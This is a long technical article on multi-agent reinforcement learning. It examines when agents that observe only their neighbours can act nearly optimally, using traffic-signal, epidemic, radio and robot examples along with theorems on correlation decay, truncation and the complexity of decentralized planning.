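# When agents that see only their neighbours can act well together

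## What it means for local observation to be enough

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in a shared environment, each using whatever information it has. Examples include traffic signals, warehouse robots, radio transmitters and networked language models. Usually no member observes the whole environment. A traffic signal has detectors on its own approaches and may have a cable to the next junction, and a starling in a flock tracks only some of the birds around it. Control theorists, economists and computer scientists have long asked when agents with such limited information can together do as well, or nearly as well, as agents that observe everything.

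The question matters in practice because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten signals with twenty possible queue lengths each have about ten trillion joint states, and an eleventh signal multiplies that by twenty. A rule that uses the queue lengths at only five signals has to cover 3.2 million states. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright point out in *Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* that computing the best rule for a whole network is intractable in the worst case, even when each agent's next state depends only on its immediate neighbours.

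### A row of traffic signals

Ten traffic signals along a main street, numbered from west to east, can serve as an example. Each signal is an agent. Its state is the number of cars waiting at its junction, its action is which road gets the next green, and its reward is minus the number of waiting cars, so shorter queues score higher. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The signals share one goal, which is to maximize the average of all their rewards, added up over time. Each further time step multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward five steps away counts for 59% of an immediate one, and a reward twenty steps away for 12%.

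The dependence graph has a node for each agent and an edge wherever one agent directly affects another's next state or reward. Signal 4 has edges to signals 3 and 5 because it sends cars to both and receives cars from both. The κ-hop neighbourhood of an agent contains every agent within κ edges of it, including itself, so the 2-hop neighbourhood of signal 4 is signals 2 to 6. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses almost the same example. Each stretch of road is an agent with a queue for every turn, and its queues at the next time step depend only on the queues and lights of adjoining stretches.

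A local policy uses only the states in an agent's own neighbourhood, while a fully informed policy may use the states of all ten agents. The optimality gap of a local policy is the difference in value between it and the best fully informed policy. Local observation is enough when some local policy has a small gap. How small the gap must be depends on the application. A city may accept 2% more waiting in exchange for cheap signals, but the same loss may be unacceptable in air traffic control.

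### The argument from nearby correlation

The case for locality starts with the fact that distant events often have little or no effect on an agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a driver, who has to account for the cars alongside but not for traffic on another continent. Effects also weaken as they travel. A green light releases a tight group of cars, called a platoon, which spreads out as it moves down the street. According to the National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Rural Highways* (2024), even the best coordination between two signals brings no benefit if platoons disperse before reaching the second one, and the distance between the signals is generally the most important factor.

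Delay also limits how far an agent needs to see. If a disturbance moves one hop per step, it can't reach an agent more than ten hops away within ten steps. Schmidt and Cui (2026) extend this idea in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* to very large, sparsely connected networks whose agents all share one policy. They conclude that, for a task ending at time T, the best policy at time t needs only the (T − t)-hop neighbourhood.

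Signal 2 directly affects, and is directly affected by, only signals 1 and 3. Whatever happens at signal 9 reaches signal 2 late and weakened, if at all. So the best action at signal 2 depends mainly on the nearby queues, and ignoring the rest of the street makes performance only slightly worse.

*Correlation Decay in Random Decision Networks* (Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber, 2009) gives the best formal version of this reasoning. In its model, each agent chooses one action from a finite list. The total reward is a sum of terms, each depending on the choice of a single agent or the choices of two agents joined by an edge. The terms are drawn at random, and the agents observe the results. The paper defines an agent's bonus for an action as the change in the best achievable total for the entire network if the agent takes that action instead of a fixed reference action. An agent that could calculate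 its bonuses exactly would pick the action with the largest one.

The bonus depends on the whole network, but an agent can approximate it by working outward through its neighbours and their neighbours for r hops and filling in arbitrary values at the edge of what it can observe. Gamarnik and colleagues say that correlation decays if those arbitrary values matter less and less, on average, as r grows. They also require that near-ties between an agent's best and second-best actions be rare. The agent then picks the optimal action with high probability, because a small error in the bonus seldom changes which action comes first. If the influence of the arbitrary values halves with every hop, two more hops halve the bound on the chance of a wrong choice. The radius an agent needs depends on the error it can tolerate, not on the size of the network. Gamarnik and colleagues call this the decentralization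 of optimal actions, following Rusmevichientong and van Roy (2003), in *Decentralized decision-making in a large team with local information*.

This strong result also assumes something the informal argument leaves out, that agents care enough about their own choice relative to their neighbours' choices. Gamarnik and colleagues work out one case in which each agent has two actions, its own preference is drawn uniformly from −I₁ to I₁, and each pairwise term is drawn uniformly from −I₂ to I₂. They prove decay if (5I₂/2I₁)(Δ − 1)² is below 1, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. On a row of signals Δ is 2, so the proof applies when I₂ is below 40% of I₁. On a street grid Δ is 4 and the limit drops to about 4%. Decay may well continue past those limits, since the condition is sufficient and nobody has shown it to be necessary. Still, stronger coupling and more neighbours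 both make it harder to guarantee that a local view is enough.

### Three claims that travel together

The informal argument contains three separate claims:

- Direct interaction is local. Each agent affects only its neighbours in a single step.
- Correlation is short-range. A change at one agent has little effect on agents far away.
- Local observation suffices. Some local policy has a small optimality gap.

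It is easy to slip from the first item on this list to the last. *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* (Zhao, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) notes that in many robot tasks the agents are "only weakly coupled", with largely local interactions and a reward that splits into local parts, and reasons that local observations may therefore be sufficient for optimal decisions. The "may" is important because weak coupling alone does not guarantee that they are.

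Local interactions can have long-range effects. For example, each signal might pass a fixed share of any disturbance to the next signal east, and to no other. The graph is the same row whatever the share is.

| Share passed on | 1st neighbour | 5th neighbour | 20th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each agent in a row passes half of a disturbance to the next, only about 3% reaches the fifth neighbour, which can ignore the source. When agents pass on all of it, every agent receives the whole disturbance, however long the row. A jammed street comes close to this, because a blocked exit stops the junction behind it, which stops the one behind that.

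Branching makes things worse because a disturbance can reach the same agent by several routes. On a street grid where each junction passes half of a disturbance east and half south, the junction three blocks east and two blocks south is also five hops from the source. Ten routes lead to it, each carrying 1/32 of the original disturbance, so it receives 31% instead of 3%. Researchers therefore use an influence matrix, a table whose entries bound how much a change in one agent's state can shift another agent's next state. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve their policies by trial and error, separates how far a disturbance can spread from whether it fades. The graph determines which agents a disturbance can reach in t steps. Whether it fades on the way depends on the table's entries, and the paper needs a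 further condition on the table as a whole to prove that it does.

Discounting also reduces the influence of distant agents. Qu and colleagues prove that the bound on how much an agent's long-run value depends on another agent always shrinks by at least a factor of γ per hop. This holds even on the street where every signal passes on everything, because the disturbance takes time to arrive and later rewards count for less. Over five hops, the factor is 59% at γ = 0.9 and 95% at γ = 0.99. The cars at the far end wait just as long whatever the value of γ, which only changes how much the planner counts that wait. The reduction is therefore small for a planner who cares about the next hour's traffic.

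Local observation can be insufficient even when effects are short-range. Suppose the street has a reversible middle lane, and each signal sets the lane's direction on its own block. Every morning the heavy traffic runs east or west with equal chance, and only signal 1 has a detector that shows which. Matching the lane on signal 1's block to the traffic adds 100 to the street's reward. The lane jams wherever two adjacent blocks have opposite directions, and each jam subtracts 100. All ten signals choose at the same moment.

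No queue spills into another here, and a change of direction on one block alters the rewards only there and next door. Effects could hardly be shorter in range. A fully informed policy sends all ten blocks the right way and earns 100 every day. But if each signal has a view of eight hops or fewer, signal 10 has no information about the traffic at signal 1, and its choice matches on only half the days. On the other days either signal 1 gives up its 100 or two blocks somewhere along the street point at each other and cancel it. No local policy can average more than 50. The gap is half the achievable value, and it stays there until the view reaches all nine hops. (Schmidt and Cui's result does not apply, since they average rewards over a network that grows without limit, where a single signal at one end has no weight.)

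The error arises because "correlation" can refer to the effects of a change or to the best actions. Here the effects of a change stop after one hop, but the best action at signal 10 depends entirely on a state nine hops away. Gamarnik and colleagues assume the second kind of correlation decays, and their conclusion follows from that assumption. Qu and colleagues state that their fading property concerns values under a given policy, not the optimal solution. A reader who mistakes a theorem about the first kind for one about the second will think local observation is much safer than anyone has proved.

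Local interaction can make the best joint action quick to compute even when local observation is not enough to choose it. Garrido-Merchán takes a chain of twenty agents with five actions each, where only adjacent agents interact. Checking every joint action means going through about 95 trillion of them, while passing one small table along each link finds the exact optimum in 475 operations. This saving comes from local interaction alone. But the tables pass from one end of the chain to the other, so the action at the far end can depend on information from the near end. The same method would easily solve the reversible lane.

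### Rounds of messages and hops of view

Exchanging messages with their neighbours would help the signals, but information would travel only one hop per round. After one round, an agent has its neighbours' states. In the second round, the neighbours can forward what they received in the first, which adds everything two hops away. After κ rounds, an agent can hold at most the information in its κ-hop neighbourhood, and it holds exactly that if every agent forwards everything.

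Computer scientists study this as the LOCAL model, which allows messages of any length and unlimited computation between rounds. Even so, an algorithm that runs for T rounds is equivalent to a function from radius-T neighbourhoods to outputs, as *It does not matter how you define locally checkable labelings* (2026) sets out. *Almost Lossless Transfer for Cuttable Distributed Problems* (2026) also includes the names of agents one hop further out in the view, and the same principle holds. Real radios and cables carry less, so for them the κ-hop view is an upper limit.

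The equivalence lets us prove things about communication without tracing any messages. A university lecture, *Local neighborhoods* (2023), explains that if no mapping from radius-T views to actions solves a problem, then no T-round algorithm solves it either. On the street with the reversible lane, signal 10 is no better off after eight rounds of messages, but the ninth solves the problem. The equivalence assumes that conditions stay the same while the messages travel. If queues change every round, a report from nine hops away is nine rounds old when it arrives, and a direct view would be more useful.

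### What different evidence can test

Measurements of working systems, such as traffic counts or recordings of flocks, mostly provide evidence about whether correlation is short-range. On the reversible-lane street, local policies would lose half the value even though detectors would show no correlation between distant queues.

Theorems about fading influence bound how much distant agents affect value, and they are often also used to make learning feasible. The algorithm of Qu and colleagues finds a local policy close to a stationary point, meaning one that small adjustments barely improve. This guarantee concerns the search among local policies and does not bound the optimality gap, which is how far the best local policy falls short of a fully informed one.

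Simulations come closer, since they measure joint performance directly, but most compare trained policies only with one another. Zhao and colleagues trained agents that observed the nearest 2, 4, 6 or 8 other agents in one task, and agents with three different viewing distances in another, and found comparable returns across the settings in each task. This is decent evidence that, in those tasks, a wider view adds little over that range. It doesn't rule out a much better policy that needs a wider view than any of the agents had. On the reversible-lane street, the best policies with views of 2, 4, 6 and 8 hops all earn 50, so comparing them would show no benefit from seeing further. Detecting the 50 they miss requires either computing the fully informed optimum, which is possible for ten signals but usually infeasible for a city, or proving a bound on it.

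## How locality is written into multi-agent models

Much of the theory of local observation uses a single model, the network Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes decisions over time in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history. The network version divides the state and the action among n agents on a dependence graph. Write sᵢ for the state of agent i, aᵢ for its action, N(i) for the agent together with its neighbours, and a prime for the next time step. Qu and colleagues define the joint transition probability as a product with one term per agent:

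P(s′ | s, a) = P(s₁′ | s_N(1), a₁) × P(s₂′ | s_N(2), a₂) × … × P(sₙ′ | s_N(n), aₙ)

The global reward, whose discounted sum the agents again try to maximize, is the average of the local rewards:

r(s, a) = [r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + rₙ(sₙ, aₙ)] / n

The product makes the model much smaller. For twenty agents in a row, with two states and two actions each, a full transition table has 2⁶⁰ entries, about a billion billion. The product needs at most 16 probabilities per agent, or 320 in all.

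The product also rules out common shocks, such as a rainstorm that slows every junction in a city at once, because the agents' next states are independent given the current states and actions. The modeller can add the weather as an extra node, but that node neighbours every junction, so any two junctions are then at most two hops apart.

To keep the notation simple, Qu and colleagues include only an agent's own action in its term, but their results also hold when the term includes neighbours' actions. The row of traffic signals needs the broader version, because the queue at signal 4 grows when signal 3 turns green. Edges can also run one way, in which case an agent's neighbours are the agents with an edge pointing to it.

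### An epidemic as a worked case

Qu and colleagues give the example of an infection that people can catch repeatedly. Each agent is a person who is either susceptible or infected, and its action is to choose a level of protection, such as vaccination. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours stays healthy for another step with probability (1 − β)ᵏ, where the transmission rate β depends on the protection chosen. An infected person recovers with a fixed probability and becomes susceptible again. The local reward is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for an infected one, minus the cost of protection.

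Suppose protection costs 0.2 per step and cuts β from 0.2 to 0.05. With one infected neighbour, it raises the chance of staying healthy from 80% to 95%, which doesn't cover the cost within that step. With three, it raises the chance from 51% to 86%, which is enough to cover the cost. So the best action depends on k. But in the basic version of the model, a policy uses only the agent's own state, so a susceptible person must act the same way with no infected neighbours as with three.

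Letting the policy use the neighbours' states fixes that problem but may not be enough, because the average reward also depends on everyone this person would go on to infect. Protection is worth more if the neighbours are healthy and have healthy neighbours of their own, so its value depends on people two or more hops away.

### Four graphs that may differ

In a graph of agents, an edge can mean that one agent affects another's state or reward, observes it, or can send it messages. Two agents linked in one of these ways need not be linked in the others. *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value Functions* (2022) defines separate graphs for observation and for reward. In the communication tasks of *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only graph shows which processors exchange messages, but the reward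 may depend on every processor's output and on how much they communicate.

Local policies can fail even among three agents if agents that affect each other can't observe each other. In the radio example of Qu and colleagues, two users are neighbours if they share an access point, and if both transmit to it in the same step, neither packet gets through. They may not be able to hear each other. Suppose users A and C share an access point, while B, who sits between them, has one to itself. A and C can each observe B's queue but not each other's. In every step, each user has a new packet with probability 1/2, and the packet expires at the end of the step.

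No user affects another's state here, since new packets arrive regardless of what anyone does. Only A and C affect each other's rewards, but the observation graph links A to B and B to C, and does not link A to C.

With full information, A and C can deliver a packet whenever at least one of them has one, which is 75% of the time. With local policies, if A transmits a fraction p of its packets and C a fraction q, they deliver an average of (p + q − pq)/2 packets per step, which is at most 1/2. Taking turns or using B's queue as a shared random signal doesn't raise this limit. If A observes C instead of B, it still observes only one other agent, but the two can now deliver a packet 75% of the time, because C can transmit whenever it has a packet and A can transmit only when C has none.

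Passing messages through B wouldn't help if each hop takes a step, because C's report would reach A after the packet had expired.

Learning may need another set of links. An agent that improves by trial and error must learn how its actions changed other agents' rewards, including the rewards of agents it never observes in operation. *Distributed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Directed Coordination Graph* (2022) therefore derives a separate learning graph, along which agents send one message per training episode. In the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, agents also exchange messages within κ hops during training and none afterwards.

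### Older models and what they assume

Researchers wrote locality into models in several other ways before the network Markov decision process became common, and some are still used.

| Model | What is local | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Factored decision process | Each component's next state depends on a few others | One controller chooses a single action for the whole system |
| Coordination graph | Each term of the joint value involves a few agents | The joint value really is a sum of such terms |
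| Network-distributed partially observable model | Each reward term involves a few agents | No agent affects another's state or observations |
| Interaction-driven model | Agents affect each other only in certain situations | Agents can recognize those situations |
| Mean-field model | Each agent responds to the distribution of agents nearby | Agents are interchangeable |

Factored processes simplify the description of a system but leave the decision with one controller, whereas coordination graphs split the action among agents. Garrido-Merchán explains that the computation needed to find the best joint action grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is roughly the number of agents the largest intermediate table covers. A chain has a width of one, which is why the twenty-agent chain was easy to solve. The width rises to ten on a ten-by-ten street grid, where a single table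 can have almost ten million entries if each agent has five actions. The max-plus method avoids these tables by passing messages around the grid's cycles, but its answer on such graphs is only approximate.

Local rewards don't guarantee that the joint value is a sum of local terms. The value includes future rewards, which depend on more distant agents with every step. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learned value function doesn't split over the graph unless the designer builds the split into it, which in turn limits the functions it can represent. (If each agent has its own payoff instead of a shared one, the corresponding model is a graphical game.)

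In network-distributed models, agents interact only through rewards. These models suit fixed cameras that must aim at the same target to locate it, since turning one camera doesn't move another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses two robots that have to meet on a grid to show how easily the required independence can fail. The robots are independent if each moves on its own and observes only its own position. They stop being independent if both can push the same obstacle, because the result of one robot's push then depends on the other's, or if one robot's flashlight changes what the other can see. These models don't cover traffic or epidemics, where the agents' states affect each other directly.

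Interaction-driven models allow such effects only in some places. *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, 2012) studies two robots that must pass through a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each robot needs the other's position only near the doorway, and can ask for it. When there was no penalty for asking, one robot asked in every cell it passed through. When each query carried a penalty of 0.3 and movement was unreliable, it asked only in the cells just before the doorway.

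This illustrates well how an agent's need for information can depend on where it is. But the other robot followed a fixed policy in that test, and the general method has each robot plan as though its partners were following the best fully informed policy. Real partners with a limited view may behave differently.

Mean-field models replace the identities of nearby agents with their distribution. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a graph whose nodes are the places or conditions an agent can be in, rather than the agents themselves. An agent moves along the edges, and its reward and next state depend on its own state, its own action and the share of agents in each neighbouring state. The input to the value function therefore stays the same size however many agents there are, but all agents must be identical. Averaging over neighbours can also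 discard information an agent needs. For example, the average queue at neighbouring junctions would not be enough for a traffic signal to distinguish twenty cars about to arrive from the west from twenty that had just left to the east.

### Why hidden information makes planning hard

Many of these models are special cases of the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. All agents share one reward, each receives its own observations, and any agent's action may affect the state, the reward and every agent's observations. A policy maps an agent's whole history of observations to an action. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether some set of policies reaches a given reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents, when the number of time steps is smaller than the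 number of states.

NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in the class, so no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Known exact algorithms for a single agent with partial observation need only exponential time.

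The extra difficulty comes from having to predict agents whose information is hidden. Garrido-Merchán shows this with two rescuers who must each choose between two doors, one of which has a victim behind it. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a separate penalty if they choose different doors. A planner with both signals would average 6. If the penalty is 2 points, rescuers who follow their own signals average 5.36. If it is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do best by ignoring the signals and always going to the same door, which averages 0.

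The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but the penalty for failing to predict the partner differs. Each rescuer's choice depends on a signal the other never receives. A single agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities for the hidden state. A rescuer also needs probabilities for what the partner has observed, so a planner has to choose complete rules for both rescuers together. With two possible observations per step and two actions, each agent has 128 possible rules over three steps and about 10³⁰⁸ over ten.

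The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover an n-by-n grid so that all adjacent tiles are compatible and a particular tile sits in the corner. In the task, each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for adjacent squares, or the wrong tile for the corner.

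Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each needs an answer for every square, and all the answers must fit together. They can be sure of losing nothing only if the whole grid has a valid tiling. If both knew both squares, they could choose answers for each pair of squares separately, without a complete tiling. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, 40 random bits are enough to choose the two squares, but each agent's policy must give an answer for more than a million squares.

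The difficulty already arises with two agents, the smallest possible network, so a sparse dependence graph doesn't remove it by itself. It also remains when the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state but nobody can combine them. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for three agents by adding one that observes everything and can do nothing, and Melo and colleagues note that it also holds for two.

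Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem drops to NP-complete if no agent affects another's state or observations and the combined observations reveal the state. Each agent can then act on its current state instead of its whole history. A robot with 100 possible positions and 20 steps needs a table of 2,000 entries, whereas a general policy would need an entry for each of up to 10⁴⁰ histories. There are still exponentially many tables to choose from, but each is short enough to check quickly.

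If the agents also share a single goal state and every action has the same cost, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because each agent can take its own quickest route. The shared goal doesn't help without the independence. Free communication that reveals the full state also makes the problem polynomial, but only in the number of joint states and actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Approximating the optimum is in general just as hard as finding it, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite.

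Epidemics and traffic don't meet the independence condition. Work on network Markov decision processes usually limits the policies instead, letting them use current states but not histories. This keeps policies short but can discard useful information. If someone has caught the same infection four times, their neighbours are a likely source, but a policy based only on that person's current state can't take this into account. The optimality gap of such a policy may therefore come partly from its lack of memory, and letting agents see more of the network wouldn't necessarily fix that.

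### What local rewards add to learning

Agents that don't know the model have to learn which actions earn rewards, and this is much harder if they receive only the total reward. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a simple task. Each of n agents has two actions, one of which always earns 1 and the other 0. There is one state and one time step, and the learner is told only the average reward.

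The proof counts the policies that the learner could end up with. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of results, and a deterministic learner can end up with at most that many policies. If the correct actions are random, any fixed policy gets about half of them right, and its chance of getting nearly all of them right shrinks exponentially with n. The number of possible policies must therefore grow exponentially with n for the learner to have a reasonable chance of finding a good one. To come within 5% of the optimum, it needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials in the worst case. The proof then extends the result to learners that randomize.

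Bagnell and Ng illustrate this with 100,000 traffic lights, which they say may need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With them included, the formula gives about 2,800 days, still more than seven years. If each light received its own reward, two days would be enough in this task, one for each action.

For more realistic tasks, Bagnell and Ng prove that a learner with access to all the local rewards needs a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. The learner estimates a small table of transition probabilities and rewards for each agent. More agents mean more tables that could be wrong, but the chance of a large error in any one table falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials compensate for many more agents. The result assumes that the learner knows the graph,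 that neighbourhoods are small, and that exploration reaches every local situation often enough. The bound applies only to the number of trials, and finding a good policy from the tables may still take a great deal of computation.

Using local rewards to learn about the system is different from having each agent maximize its own reward. Suppose the radio users A and C each have a packet 90% of the time. Each gains by transmitting, whatever the other does, so agents that maximize only their own deliveries will both transmit whenever they can. Together they then deliver 0.18 packets per step, whereas A alone would deliver 0.9 if C never transmitted.

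*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) proposes a compromise between training each agent on the team's total reward and training it only on its own. When an agent evaluates an action, it counts another agent's rewards only from the first step at which the action could have affected that agent through the dependence graph. In a foraging game, one standard learning algorithm scored 0.89 with this method, 0.68 with the team's total reward and 0.66 with each agent's own. The method did not help in a combat game, so its benefit depends on the task and perhaps on how well the agents can learn the graph.

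### When a neighbour comes from outside the view

Le and Ta's graph can change from step to step, as it must when agents move. For this, they assume that an agent's current state reveals which others can affect its next state. They also give an example in which the assumption fails. Each agent's state is what it observes within a limited field of view, and an agent just outside that field can step into it and change the observer's next state. The observer's current state contains no sign of that agent, so a graph drawn from current observations has no edge between them.

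Le and Ta suggest that the overall effect can be negligible if such entries are rare. How rare they are depends on speed. Suppose robots can see for 5 metres and move up to 1 metre per step. Two robots heading towards each other can get 2 metres closer in one step, so any robot between 5 and 7 metres away could come into view. If robots are spread evenly, that ring contains almost as many of them as the visible area does. At a tenth of the speed, the ring is narrower and contains only 8% as many robots as the visible area. Even rare entries can matter if an opponent chooses when to appear.

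Gu and colleagues avoid the missing edge by putting places on the graph. If no robot can cross more than one cell of the floor per step, the edges between cells stay fixed, and the model already includes a robot in the next cell as a possible influence. This corrects the transition probabilities, but a robot still gets no warning of a newcomer, because an agent's policy in that model uses only its own location and the share of agents there.

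## Theorems on how influence fades with distance

Discounting reduces the influence of distant agents on an agent's value by at least a factor of γ per hop. Qu and colleagues prove this by following a change through the network step by step.

### A change needs time to arrive

The theorem applies when every agent follows a fixed policy that uses only its own state, and every reward lies between 0 and R. Agent i's Q-function, Qᵢ(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of its own rewards if the network starts in state s, the agents first take the actions a, and they all follow their policies from then on. The theorem compares two sets of starting states and first actions that are identical within κ hops of agent i but may differ beyond that.

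1. At time 0, agent i has the same state and action in both cases, so it earns the same reward.
2. Its state at time 1 depends only on itself and its neighbours at time 0, and its action at time 1 depends only on that state. If κ is at least 1, the probabilities are still the same in both cases.
3. Its neighbours' states at time 1 depend in turn on agents two hops away at time 0. By time t, agent i's state and action depend on the starting point only within t hops. Its expected reward is therefore the same in both cases up to and including time κ.
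4. From time κ + 1 onwards the expected rewards may differ, but never by more than R, and the reward at time t has weight γᵗ.

Adding up the largest possible differences gives the bound:

γ^(κ+1) R + γ^(κ+2) R + γ^(κ+3) R + … = γ^(κ+1) × R/(1 − γ)

On the street of traffic signals, with queues of 0 to 19 cars, the best and worst rewards differ by 19, so R is 19. At γ = 0.9 a signal's value can vary by at most 190, and signals five or more hops away can account for at most 112 of that.

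No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose an agent κ + 1 hops away keeps its state forever, every agent in between copies the one before it, and agent i earns R whenever its state is 1. If the distant agent starts at 1 instead of 0, the difference reaches agent i at time κ + 1 and raises every reward from then on by R, which gives exactly the bound.

The proof also requires the policies to be local, because an agent that reacts to what it observes passes information on through its actions. If agents observe m hops away and their actions affect their neighbours' next states, a change can travel m + 1 hops in one step. Discounting then reduces influence only once every m + 1 hops. Under a fully informed policy, a change anywhere can affect every agent one step later, so the theorem is almost useless for fully informed policies, which are the benchmark for local ones.

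Influence fades faster with distance if the system's starting point also matters less over time. Qu and colleagues prove that the decay factor per hop falls from γ to γμ if, under any policy and from any start, the gap between the probabilities of each agent's states and actions and their long-run values is multiplied by μ at every step. By the time a difference in distant agents' starting states or actions can affect agent i, agent i behaves in nearly the same way with or without that difference.

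Qu and colleagues report that a weaker form of fading also survives when the graph changes, if each step has a new random set of links and long links are exponentially rarer than short ones. They leave open what happens if the links change arbitrarily.

### Dropping the distant agents

With twenty queue lengths and two actions per signal, a full Q-function for the ten signals has 40¹⁰ entries, about ten million billion. Truncation replaces it with a smaller table for each signal, covering only the states and actions within κ hops. Each entry is a weighted average of the full Q-function over everything further away. The weights can be chosen freely, even with all the weight on empty queues, because every value being averaged is within the theorem's bound of the true one, and so the average is too. At κ = 1, no signal's table has more than 64,000 entries.

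To improve its policy, an agent has to estimate how its actions affect the reward of the whole network. Qu and colleagues show that it can add up the truncated values of the agents within κ hops and ignore the rest. The truncated values of more distant agents don't depend on its action, so they don't affect which action it should prefer. The error in the resulting direction of improvement is again proportional to γ^(κ+1).

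The Scalable Actor Critic algorithm alternates between two stages. In the first, the agents follow their current policies for a while and update their tables after each step. Each agent moves the entry for its neighbourhood's states and actions at that step towards the reward it received plus γ times the entry for those at the next step, as if the neighbourhood were the whole network. In the second stage, each agent adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that the nearby tables indicate is better. At κ = 0, each agent ignores all the others.

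The proof that the policies come close to a stationary point bounds the gradient, the slope of the value with respect to the policies. After enough training, this bound shrinks as κ grows, in proportion to γ^(κ+1), but its other factors are large. The gradient also has a maximum size that holds for any policies, even untrained ones. At γ = 0.9, the bound for trained policies is no tighter than this maximum until κ reaches 67.

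Qu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a line of eight agents with two states and two actions each, at γ = 0.7. Only agent 1 earns rewards, and only while its state is 1. Agent 1's state copies that of agent 2. Each agent in the middle moves to state 0 if it chooses action 0. If it chooses action 1, it moves to state 1 with probability 1 when its right-hand neighbour is in state 1, and with probability 0.8 when that neighbour is in state 0. The last agent's state copies its action.

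The best policy is for everyone to always choose action 1, which is worth 0.417. As κ rose from 0 to 4, the gap between this optimum and the learned policies shrank roughly exponentially, with little left to gain after κ = 1. Qu and colleagues attribute the lack of further progress beyond κ = 4 to the difficulty of training with larger tables and to noise, since any remaining improvement was only about 0.001.

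The results are far better than the guarantee, which at γ = 0.7 gives no useful bound until κ = 13, more hops than the line contains. But the test is easy. A neighbour can change a middle agent's next state with probability at most 0.2, so influence fades much faster than the discount factor requires, and the best policy needs no observation. Each agent's policy used only that agent's own state throughout, and κ changed only how much of the network the agent took into account while learning. The test therefore supports truncation as an aid to learning, but does not show whether agents need a wider view when they act.

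### The price of a wider radius

The largest possible value is R/(1 − γ), so γ^(κ+1) is the bound as a share of that maximum. To bring it down to 1%, an agent needs a neighbourhood of the following size, counting the agent itself:

| Discount factor | Hops needed | Agents included on a line | Agents included on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 19 | 181 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 917 | 420,445 |

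The two ends of the ten-signal street are nine hops apart, so at γ = 0.9 the theorem does not justify leaving out any signal if the error must stay below 1%.

The size of the tables depends on how many agents are within κ hops. With two states per agent and κ = 3, a neighbourhood on a line has 7 agents and 128 joint states. On a grid, it has 25 agents and about 33.5 million joint states. The tables also cover actions, so with two actions per agent they need 16,384 entries on the line and about a million billion on the grid. Larger tables also slow learning, because the agents must visit each combination often enough to estimate its value.

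A larger κ therefore reduces the error exponentially, but the computation needed can grow much faster than the error shrinks. Truncation is practical when the graph is close to a line, when a rough answer is enough, or when influence fades much faster than γ.

Tables of any size fail if states are continuous, as temperatures are. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces tables with a limited number of features calculated from the states and actions within κ + 1 hops. The error comes from truncation, limited data and imperfect features, and only the truncation part shrinks exponentially with κ. The result assumes that influence fades with distance, and it too guarantees only a near-stationary point.

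### When later rewards count in full

In many systems the natural goal is a high long-run average, such as the average number of packets a radio network delivers per step. There is then no discount factor, so delay alone no longer weakens influence. On the street where every signal passes on a disturbance in full, a change at signal 1 reaches signal 10 after nine steps. Its effect there counts for 39% at γ = 0.9, but it counts in full under average reward, however long the street is.

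Something about the system itself must therefore make influence fade. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a sufficient condition based on the influence matrix. Each row lists the influences on one agent, and an entry of 1 means a change can turn an impossible outcome into a certain one. Agent i's entry for itself covers changes in both its state and its action.

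If each agent's row sums to at most some number ρ below 1, each hop multiplies influence by at most ρ. This is called the Dobrushin row-sum test, after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin, who worked on related conditions for random fields in the 1960s.

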